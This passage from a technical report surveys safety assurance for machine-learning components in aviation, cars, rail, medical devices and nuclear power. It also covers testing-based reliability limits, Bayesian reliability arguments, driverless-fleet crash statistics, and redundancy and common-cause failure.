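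The industry's own standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is not finished. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing it since they published their statement of concerns in 2021. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target then slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. The requirements below therefore come from the 2025 draft.

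The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure the constituent as a single unit. For the detector, it might contain the program that crops and brightens the camera image, the network, and the program that turns the network's scores into boxes on the display. Assuring these parts together makes sense because an error in the cropping could hide a person, as could an error in the weights.

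The draft applies only to supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service, and to functions no higher than DAL C. It would cover the taxiing detector as a backup for two watchful pilots, but not if the pilots relied on it. The standard's second issue is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The US regulator, the FAA, has started from individual products instead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how the FAA agreed on a way to approve a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, its training data and its training process, along with test results. The function is only DAL D because the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA did not relax the requirements just because the network was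 one part of a larger program.

The three authors, one of whom works for Collins, give no error rates for the network. It was also a much easier case than an obstacle detector. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably check its output against a calculated correct answer for any input, whereas nobody can calculate whether a photograph contains a person.

### AMLAS and a pedestrian detector

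In 2021 the University of York published its own method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages: defining the model's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. It differs from EASA's method mainly in that each stage produces part of a written argument, which the developer can insert into the system's safety case. AMLAS also calls for a verification data set that the development team cannot see, which protects against the lucky-winner problem described above.

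Markus Borg and colleagues tried AMLAS on SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, in *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023). They built it for a simulator and a deliberately small ODD, then published the complete argument for the safety of its trained component. Their requirements for the model included these:

- It must detect at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

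The second requirement is stricter than it looks. If a model missed 7 percent of pedestrians and its misses were independent, it would miss the same pedestrian at least twice in about 4 percent of sequences, which is four times the permitted share. It would have to miss no more than about 3 percent to meet the requirement. Misses tend to occur together, because glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next, so the model might need an even lower miss rate.

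These figures are far from the driverless train's limit of one missed person in 10,000, although they are measured per image or short sequence and the train's limit is per encounter. If the model misses a pedestrian for half a second, it may still detect them in time to brake. To compare the figures, engineers would have to work out how many consecutive misses the braking system can tolerate. The case study shows that a team can complete all the stages of AMLAS for a real detector. It is much weaker evidence of safety on a road, because the simulator contained only what its designers had put there.

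### Cars and trains

Carmakers have had a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) counts it among the emerging standards that extend established assurance to AI. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then analyse how the data could cause the component to violate those requirements.

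Under ISO/PAS 8800, a data set has its own life cycle, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the car's obstacle detector, a team might trace a hazard such as "the car fails to brake for a child" to a shortage of children in the training images, set a minimum number and check that the data set meets it. The specification has no ceiling like aviation's DAL C, so a carmaker can use it for an ASIL D function if the carmaker can make the safety argument. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, but must convert or withdraw it within six years.

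Railways do not yet have an equivalent. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, worked on a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the open line. Its researchers started from known weaknesses of trained models, such as sensitivity to small changes in the image, overconfidence, and data that differ from real operation. For each weakness, they set checkable requirements and specified what evidence would show that it was under control.

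This approach fits well with the existing railway process, where an independent assessor examines the evidence before approval. It also resembles a hazard analysis of the model's development, like the extra levels Qi and colleagues had to add to HAZOP. Like any such list, it can cover only weaknesses researchers already know about.

### Medical devices and nuclear power

In 2021 the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles of good machine learning practice, and an international forum of regulators issued its own version in 2025. The principles ask for data that represent the intended patients, and for training and test sets that are independent of each other. Developers have to consider whether the sets share patients, hospitals or ways of acquiring the data, which addresses the problem of near-copies across the two sets. A model that has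 learned to recognise one hospital's scanner may do well on every new patient from that hospital and fail elsewhere.

Under the principles, developers should also measure how well the clinician and the model perform together, because a model that finds more tumours in scans is of little use if doctors ignore its warnings. The principles are only a few pages long and set no numerical limits, but medicine has much more experience of approving trained models than aviation does. The FDA (the US medical device regulator) has authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI, and it can approve some future updates to a model in advance.

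Britain's nuclear regulator already had an approach to software that suits trained models quite well. It asks for two "legs" of evidence when safety depends heavily on a computer:

- Production excellence means that the developer followed good standards, managed quality and tested thoroughly.
- Independent confidence-building means that people outside the development team examine and test the finished product, preferably with different methods.

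If the first leg, production excellence, has gaps, the developer has to compensate for them. For a trained model, this leg would include most of what EASA calls learning assurance. For the other leg, an independent team could collect its own images and test the final model on them, without using the developer's data or tools.

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider both the consequences of an AI failure and how autonomous the AI is, and to design the wider plant to stay safe if the AI fails. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), produced for the British regulator, discusses challenges for assurance, including data-driven and unexpected behaviour.

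### The approaches compared

| | Required of the data | Ruled out | Highest criticality | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation: EASA concept paper, 2024** | Complete and representative for the ODD, traceable, three separate sets | Learning in operation | DAL C; DAL D for unsupervised learning | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| **Aviation: ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 draft** | Quality requirements and separate sets for training, validation and testing | Learning in operation; anything but supervised learning | DAL C | Unpublished industry standard |
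| **Cars: ISO/PAS 8800** | A managed life cycle, with analysis of how data could cause hazards | No general ban on a technique | No fixed ceiling | Voluntary specification |
| **Several industries: AMLAS** | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced; verification data hidden from developers | No general ban on a technique | No fixed ceiling | Voluntary guidance |
| **Railways: safe.trAIn** | Evidence that known weaknesses in the data are under control | No formal ban; the project had no power to set one | None set | Research results |
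| **Medical devices: good machine learning practice** | Represents the intended patients; test data independent by patient and site | No general ban on a technique | No fixed ceiling | Principles without legal force; approval of the device is a separate matter |
| **Nuclear power: Britain's two legs** | No detailed rules specific to training data | No general ban on a technique | No fixed ceiling, but high reliability claims are hard to support | Regulator's guidance, applied through licensing |

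Aviation has the most detailed rules for data and also the tightest restrictions on use. EASA has to approve a product before anyone flies with it, and it has very little experience with trained models. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's exclusion of DAL A and B to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so a carmaker following a voluntary specification with no such limit decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

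Some of the similarities in the table come from direct borrowing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the group writing ED-324 drew on the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, on AMLAS and on UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that originated with self-driving cars. EASA's concept paper also cites the white paper on the subject of data. The engineers who worked on the white paper included people from Renault and the French railways. Aviation therefore learned a good deal from the car and rail industries.

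### Does careful training make failures rare?

A team could follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a detector that misses one tug in 100. Nobody has shown that models developed this way fail less often than others, or by how much. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related objection to ED-324, that the draft emphasises the development process more than the evaluation of the model that ends up on the aircraft.

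The FAA would rather have requirements for the finished model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs. For the taxiing detector, an applicant might have to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than one vehicle in 1,000 within 100 metres, and that a slightly dirty lens does not change this.

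Regulators accept software developed under DO-178C, although nobody has shown that the standard's objectives produce a particular failure rate either. This precedent is only weak support for learning assurance so far. Airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors for four decades, with an excellent record. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and its reviewers cannot read a model's weights as they can read conventional code.

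Nobody can trust measurements of a finished model without knowing how the team obtained them. A miss rate of one in 1,000 means little if the test images were near-copies of the training images, if the team chose the best of 20 versions on the same test set, or if the labellers overlooked half the tugs in the images. Control over the data and training gives an assessor grounds to believe the number. EASA's objectives also require teams to measure the performance of both the trained and the installed model.

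The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE similarly defends the draft as "performance-based" and points to its limits on criticality and learning methods. The presentation goes too far in equating safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The software in the Airbus at Warsaw met its detailed requirements. A detector can likewise meet its target for missed people when the target is wrong.

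The British nuclear approach deals with the objection most directly, because it requires evidence about both the process and the finished product, gathered by different people. Assessors could also start with some confidence based on a good process and then update that confidence with test results, which statisticians have formalised as conservative Bayesian inference. In either case, assessors have to estimate the failure rate by testing the finished model.

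## How much testing can prove

A long run of tests without a failure is the simplest evidence that a system is reliable. Engineers need a longer run to claim a lower failure rate or to be more confident in the claim.

### The failure-free testing formula

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate. If that rate is *r* failures per hour, the chance of getting through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−rT). Engineers who want to claim a rate below *r* with confidence *C* need a test so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of passing it. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1 − *C* gives

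T = −ln(1 − C) / r

The numerator is about 4.6 for 99 percent confidence and about 3 for 95 percent. The formula also works for demands or miles instead of hours.

| Claim | Confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A flight control system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours | 99% | 4.6 billion hours |
| A nuclear protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 | 99% | 46,000 demands |
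| A driverless car causes fewer deaths per mile than US drivers, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million miles |

The last figure comes from a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, resemble real use and all pass. If the nuclear system failed once, engineers would need about 66,000 demands in total to make the same claim. They would want to fix the fault instead, but that would give them a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to trust the fixed program is to run it for a long time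 again.

### Why engineers can test a reactor trip but not a flight control system

A reactor's protection system automatically shuts down, or trips, the reactor when a quantity such as pressure passes a limit. A real demand for a trip might come once a year, but engineers can simulate demands one after another, without the wait between them. At one minute each, 46,000 simulated demands would take 32 days. With one real demand a year, passing that test would support a claim of less than one failure to trip in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

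A flight control system has no such waiting time. It reads its sensors ten or more times a second, and each command changes the aircraft's movement and therefore the next reading. The 4.6-billion-hour test would take about 525,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how test time depends on how often a system receives an input. It assumes a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and a test time of a tenth of a second per input. The table gives the average time before a system exactly at that limit would fail once.

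| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They considered the lower rows optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and testers need time to check each answer.

Running many copies at once helps only to a limited extent. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies of the fastest system. Today a company could perhaps run a million simulated flights in parallel and reach 4.6 billion hours in about 190 days. But the simulator would have to reproduce the real mix of weather, sensor faults and pilots' actions, including combinations that occur once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough flight data to check that it does.

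### Attempts to get round the limit

Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely.

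Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

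The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, run them together and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10⁸ hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow.

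Even a test with no joint failures would not show that the versions fail independently. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini looked at what an observer should believe after a perfect test. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is

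t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must either have watched the system run that long without failing or already have strong reasons to expect that it will.

Those reasons could come from the way the software was made. But if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand would estimate the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. A 1 in 12 chance of failure is much too high for a product that is supposed to almost never fail. For most methods, nobody knows whether the first ten products reached their targets.

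The 10⁻⁹ target is reasonable, even though testing before service cannot show that software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system that just met the target would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### What industries do instead

The industries mostly rely on development assurance and leave software out of the failure-rate calculation. Regulators have long known about this gap. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight systems, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

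Nobody has measured how much each part of development assurance lowers the failure rate. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found a lack of theories connecting the results of particular techniques to the properties that matter, such as the probability of failure on demand. The report says that following a standard may be good policy on average, but calls for specific evidence of what each system has achieved.

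Service provides more evidence later. If 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they accumulate 75 million hours annually. Even if all of them carried the same software, they would need about 60 years without a failure to reach 4.6 billion hours. An aircraft type that flew 100 million hours without a failure could support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 99 percent confidence. This evidence is valuable, but the limit is about 50 times the target, and passengers have to fly before anyone can collect the data.

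### Combining a good process with test results

Assessors often feel that a carefully developed system should need less testing. Bayesian inference lets them calculate how much less. They start with a prior, which states how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. However, few assessors could defend a prior that covers every rate from zero upwards.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one. Suppose an assessor has reviewed a protection system's development and is 90 percent confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴. The licence requires a pfd of at most 10⁻³. Many priors fit the assessor's partial belief, and the method selects whichever gives the worst result for the claim in question. Here, that prior puts 90 percent of the belief at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10 percent just above 10⁻³. After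 *n* demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.001)ⁿ]

This rises from 90 percent before any tests to about 96 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after about 2,660. The simple formula requires about 4,600 tests, so the assessor's belief reduces the testing needed by over 40 percent.

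The method can also be very strict. If the assessor knew only that the pfd was at most 10⁻³ with 90 percent confidence, the worst prior would put all the belief at two values, just on either side of that limit. Tests could not distinguish the two, so the confidence would stay at 90 percent however many demands the system passed.

According to ONR, the method fits British nuclear principles, which allow precedents from comparable cases where reliability data are missing and call for a margin of conservatism. The report also suggests it for self-driving cars, where road testing is slow. Without the method, engineers would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that their car's rate was below a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If they were already 90 percent sure that the rate was at most a tenth of that limit, they would need about 76 million miles. If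 they were only 50 percent sure, they would need about 300 million.

The simple formula can require fewer miles than this because its "confidence" is how often a bad system would fail the test, while Bayesian confidence is a belief about this particular car. Most of the saving therefore depends on the initial 90 percent. Learning assurance has no long service record to support such a figure, so a carmaker that just asserts 90 percent has assumed most of what it wants to prove. For trained models, the method may be useful mainly because it requires companies to state this number openly.

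### When the environment or the model changes

Every calculation so far assumes that future use resembles the tests. Suppose the train's detector misses one person in 10,000 in daylight and one in 100 at dusk. If 1 percent of encounters occur at dusk, it misses about two people in 10,000 overall. If a new timetable raises that share to 20 percent, the same detector will miss about 21 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Such predictions are also difficult for cars. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The company took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. Millions of safe miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would respond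 to a closed freeway lane.

Retraining causes a similar problem. It can change every weight in the model, so the new version might miss people whom the old one detected. Strictly, the count of failure-free tests goes back to zero. Engineers may have good reasons to think the two versions are alike, but this is a prior belief that they have to justify separately.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

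Engineers usually measure an obstacle detector's errors per image, while safety targets apply to hours or encounters. Without a driver, the train's detector could contribute no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. At 30 images a second, it processes 108,000 an hour. If every error caused a collision, it could make no more than one error in about two trillion images. The model in the earlier fault tree missed a person in one test image out of 1,000.

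The comparison is too harsh, because most images contain nobody and the model gets several chances to detect each person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how engineers can account for this when they derive a target for the model from a target for the system. Its example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign.

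The method has four steps:

1. The hazard analysis classifies a missing or false warning as minor, which allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The share for missed signs comes to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.
2. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the camera must detect the sign from 85 metres away. Braking takes about 20 metres and the pilot's reaction another 46, which leaves just over a second for detection. The camera system gets 12 images in that time.
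3. A simple rule combines the images. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of the 12, so it misses the sign only if the model fails on seven or more.
4. Engineers calculate which miss rate per image would keep the system within its allowance. If *p* is that rate and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

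Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The chance of missing a sign stays within the required one in 5,000 as long as *p* is no more than about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement for *p* at 10 percent, so a model that is wrong on one image in ten could be used, and the system would miss a sign about once in 20,000 approaches.

This result depends on the misses being independent, but consecutive images from a moving camera are nearly identical. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images in one approach out of 100, and the model misses 9.1 percent of images in the other 99. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, so the model meets its requirement. But the system now misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

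Measurements of older video trackers suggest that this happens in practice. ONR describes one that detected people about 76 percent of the times they appeared in an image. If its misses had been independent, it would have detected nearly everyone most of the time, but it missed about 22 percent of the people for over four-fifths of the time they were in view. The report concludes that the model may keep missing the same people, so using several images may not make detection more reliable.

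Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirements, not to show that a model meets them. Engineers still have to verify the finished system with realistic sequences. This is sensible, but it makes the 10 percent figure a design guide at most. The formula at the start of this section applies to the important test, which is whether the whole system misses signs. To show with 99 percent confidence that it misses no more than one sign in 5,000, engineers need about 23,000 independent approaches without a miss. If 50 aircraft each made four flights a day and passed two signs per flight, that would take about two months. Pai's calculation also leaves out false warnings, which would need their own target and tests.

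The driverless train needs a much longer test. Its limit of one missed person in 10,000 requires 46,000 encounters without a miss. A train meets someone on the track only once in 2,000 hours, so the test would take 92 million hours in ordinary service. Engineers could instead stage encounters with dummies, as they simulate demands on a reactor's protection system. The 46,000 encounters would take 160 days of continuous testing at one every five minutes. But a reactor's demands involve a few measured quantities that engineers can simulate well, while people on a railway line differ in clothing, posture, lighting and background. Engineers could stage enough encounters, but it is hard to show that they represent real ones.

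### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless cars now provide the most operating data of any safety-critical system that relies on trained models. Waymo (2026) reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas would predict. They had 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

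These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent one also favors Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The benefit may vary by city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

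| Study | Crashes counted | Fewer than human drivers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With an injured pedestrian | 93% | 85 to 97% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With an injured cyclist | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | With an injured motorcyclist | 82% | 64 to 92% |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | All crashes in the study | 68% | 60 to 76% |

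Waymo publishes 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates, but the intervals in the table are rough calculations from the published reductions and crash counts or rates. They cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, so including uncertainty about the human benchmark would widen them. The 93 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes corresponds to about seven crashes where human drivers would have had about 94, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

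The data are much weaker on deaths. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of human driving would have involved about three deaths. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo car, Waymo would be slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever caused the crash, because the human average also counts deaths regardless of fault.

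The national average is also an easy benchmark to beat. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The recall shows that some also used freeways, but the fleet's mix of roads still differs from the country's. If human drivers on the same roads had half the national death rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without a death to make the same claim.

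Serious injuries give indirect evidence about deaths. The earlier figures reported by Quartz, covering more than 220 million miles, show 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, so it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but they may not fall by the same proportion. A computer could avoid nearly all the common crashes and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed, such as failing to recognise a closed lane.

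Waymo would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without causing a death to show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars cause less than a fifth as many deaths per mile as the average US driver. It would also need to argue that miles driven on different software versions can be counted together, because a fleet's software changes over that distance.

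## Safe states, redundancy, monitors and human fallback

Engineers can rarely show by testing that a complex component almost never fails, so they also limit the harm when it fails. They can bring the system to a harmless stop, add a backup, check the component's output while it runs, or have a person take over. With such a safeguard, a train might still be safe even if its detector misses one person in 1,000, as long as whatever makes the detector fail does not also make the safeguard fail.

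### Stopping or carrying on

A safe state is a harmless condition that a system can enter when it fails. A train or a reactor usually has one, an aircraft in flight has none, and a car has one only where it can stop out of traffic.

If a system has a safe state, designers can make it fail-safe, so that a failure automatically puts it in that state. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) describes the ideal as equipment with no unsafe failure modes. Reactor trip circuits, for example, typically need a continuous signal to keep the reactor running, according to ONR. If the power supply fails, the signal stops and the reactor shuts down.

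A train's obstacle detector could work the same way. The brakes would stay off only while a fresh "path clear" message arrived ten times a second, so the train would stop if the camera lost power. This protects only against failures that stop the messages. If the model overlooked a person, it would keep sending "path clear" and the brakes would stay off.

A safe state also makes it easier to use two programs that check each other. Railway engineers in the Gothenburg area of Sweden ran two programs side by side to control signals. If the results differed, the signals turned red, so nobody had to know which program was right. The Airbus A310 had a similar pair for its flaps and slats (movable surfaces on the wings). If the two programs disagreed, the system disconnected itself, which was acceptable because the crew could land without it. Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of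 the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

If the aircraft cannot do without a function, the system that provides it must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure. A disagreement between two computers shows that one is wrong but not which one, so designers often install three or more and use the majority output.

The difficulty depends heavily on how long the backup has to last. Suppose a main computer and its backup each break down once in 1,000 hours. A car that needs 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder relies on the backup for 1/120 of an hour, so it loses both computers at a rate of about

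10⁻³ × (10⁻³ × 1/120) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is just within the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸. An aircraft with five hours left to fly would lose both at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 5,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

These figures hold only if the two computers fail independently. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical navigation units running identical software. On its first flight, in 1996, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut down as designed. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount that the backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

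### Sizewell B and the common cause term

The Ariane failure was a common cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. ONR's principles call for redundancy (spare equipment) against random failures, and for diversity and physical separation against common causes. Diverse equipment might use a different working principle, or come from a different manufacturer or design team.

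Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, is the classic example of redundancy. Its primary protection system is computerised and has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired, uses no software and does much less. Either system can shut down the reactor, so protection is lost only if both fail when a shutdown is needed.

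According to Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, engineers claimed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. The reactor needed 10⁻⁷ overall, which is what multiplying the two gives:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The multiplication is correct only if the systems fail independently. If someone had miscalculated the pressure at which the reactor must trip, and both systems used that figure, they would fail together. Engineers allow for such cases by adding a common cause term:

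(10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴) + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The added 10⁻⁵ is the best figure that ONR will generally accept for common cause failure in a simple system. For complex or novel systems, ONR may expect 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. ONR sets this limit for duplicated parts within one system, so applying it between Sizewell's two systems is only an illustration. With the extra term, protection would fail about 100 times as often as it would under the multiplication alone, and making either system ten times more reliable would improve overall reliability by less than 1 percent. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that common mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability they could claim for each system.

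According to Littlewood, 10⁻⁷ seemed acceptable anyway because the secondary system was so simple that 10⁻⁴ looked very pessimistic for it. This pessimism was supposed to make up for any dependence between the two systems. Littlewood objects that nobody knew how much dependence there was, so nobody could tell whether the pessimism was enough to cover it.

He proposed asking how likely the secondary system is to contain any design fault. If it has none, it will trip the reactor every time unless its hardware breaks down. If it has one, assessors can assume the worst, that it fails whenever the primary system does. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a design fault, the chance of both systems failing is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ again. This time the multiplication does not assume that the two systems fail on different demands. Littlewood and Rushby proved in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of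 Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that it is valid if both probabilities are known, although an assessor's doubts about one may still be connected with doubts about the other.

This is a much better argument, but it only works if the backup is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. That may be true of a circuit that compares pressure with a limit, but not of a second neural network that looks for people on the track.

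### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

When both channels are complex, designers hope that separate teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in the experiment that Butler and Finelli cite. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on the same million random inputs.

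Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. The specification did not cause either mistake. Every shared fault examined at that stage involved students from both universities.

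Littlewood and Rushby explain that redundant programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails only on a tenth of those. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Even if their failures on the hard inputs are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, rather than the once in a million expected if failures were independent across all inputs.

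The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that diversity may improve reliability less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest, not that it is useless. Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure where it did so. They mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering sensor data in software that had no diverse backup.

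AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents based on 23 models and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The paper traces many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

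Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have averaged less than one failure, so an engineer who multiplied the individual failure probabilities would have underestimated the failures by a factor of several hundred.

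### Do neural networks miss the same people?

Engineers can train a second obstacle detector far more easily than they can hire a second programming team, and they can make it differ from the first by changing the training images, the network's design or its random starting point. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, varied all three on simple image-classification tasks. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks always fail together.

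If two detectors each miss a share *p* of people and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is one in 1,000 and the detectors' misses are uncorrelated, both would miss about one person in a million. At a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about six in 10,000, so the second detector would remove only 40 percent of the misses. The limit for the driverless train is one in 10,000, which would require a correlation below about 0.1. The 0.6 figure comes from small academic data sets, and the correlation between railway detectors could be higher or lower. Engineers would have to test the two detectors together to measure it, and showing that the pair meets the limit takes as many encounters as showing it for a single detector.

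Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different mistakes. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse.

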